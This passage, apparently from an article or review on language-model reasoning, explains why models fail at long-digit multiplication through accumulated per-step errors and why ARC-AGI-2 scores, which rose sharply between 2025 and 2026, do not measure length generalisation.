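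Accumulated errors are enough to explain these results, unlike Gemma's. Multiplying two eight-digit numbers takes 64 single-digit products, and multiplying two 15-digit numbers takes 225. If a model's error rate per product stayed constant, 50% accuracy at eight digits would fall to about 9% at 15. The failure at 15 digits could therefore come from a correct procedure carried out imperfectly, or from the narrow patterns that Nikankin and colleagues found in smaller models. This question seldom arises in everyday use because, as Bolton and colleagues note, commercial systems often hand large calculations to a tool.

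Progress has been much faster on unfamiliar problems of moderate size. ARC-AGI-2 is a set of puzzles built to resist memorisation. Each shows a few pairs of coloured grids, and the solver must work out the rule connecting them and apply it to a new grid. ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the test, verified a score of 3.0% for OpenAI's o3 in May 2025 and 92.5% for GPT-5.6 Sol in July 2026. Since these puzzles also require finding a rule from examples, Xu and colleagues' results for early-2025 models probably understate what current models can do.

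A high score on ARC-AGI-2 is hard to explain by memorised answers, but it does not measure length generalisation, because models are not trained on grids up to a certain size and then tested on larger ones. Each puzzle has its own rule, which the solver applies to only one or a few new grids. A model could find the right rule every time and still make mistakes when applying it to a grid a hundred times as large.
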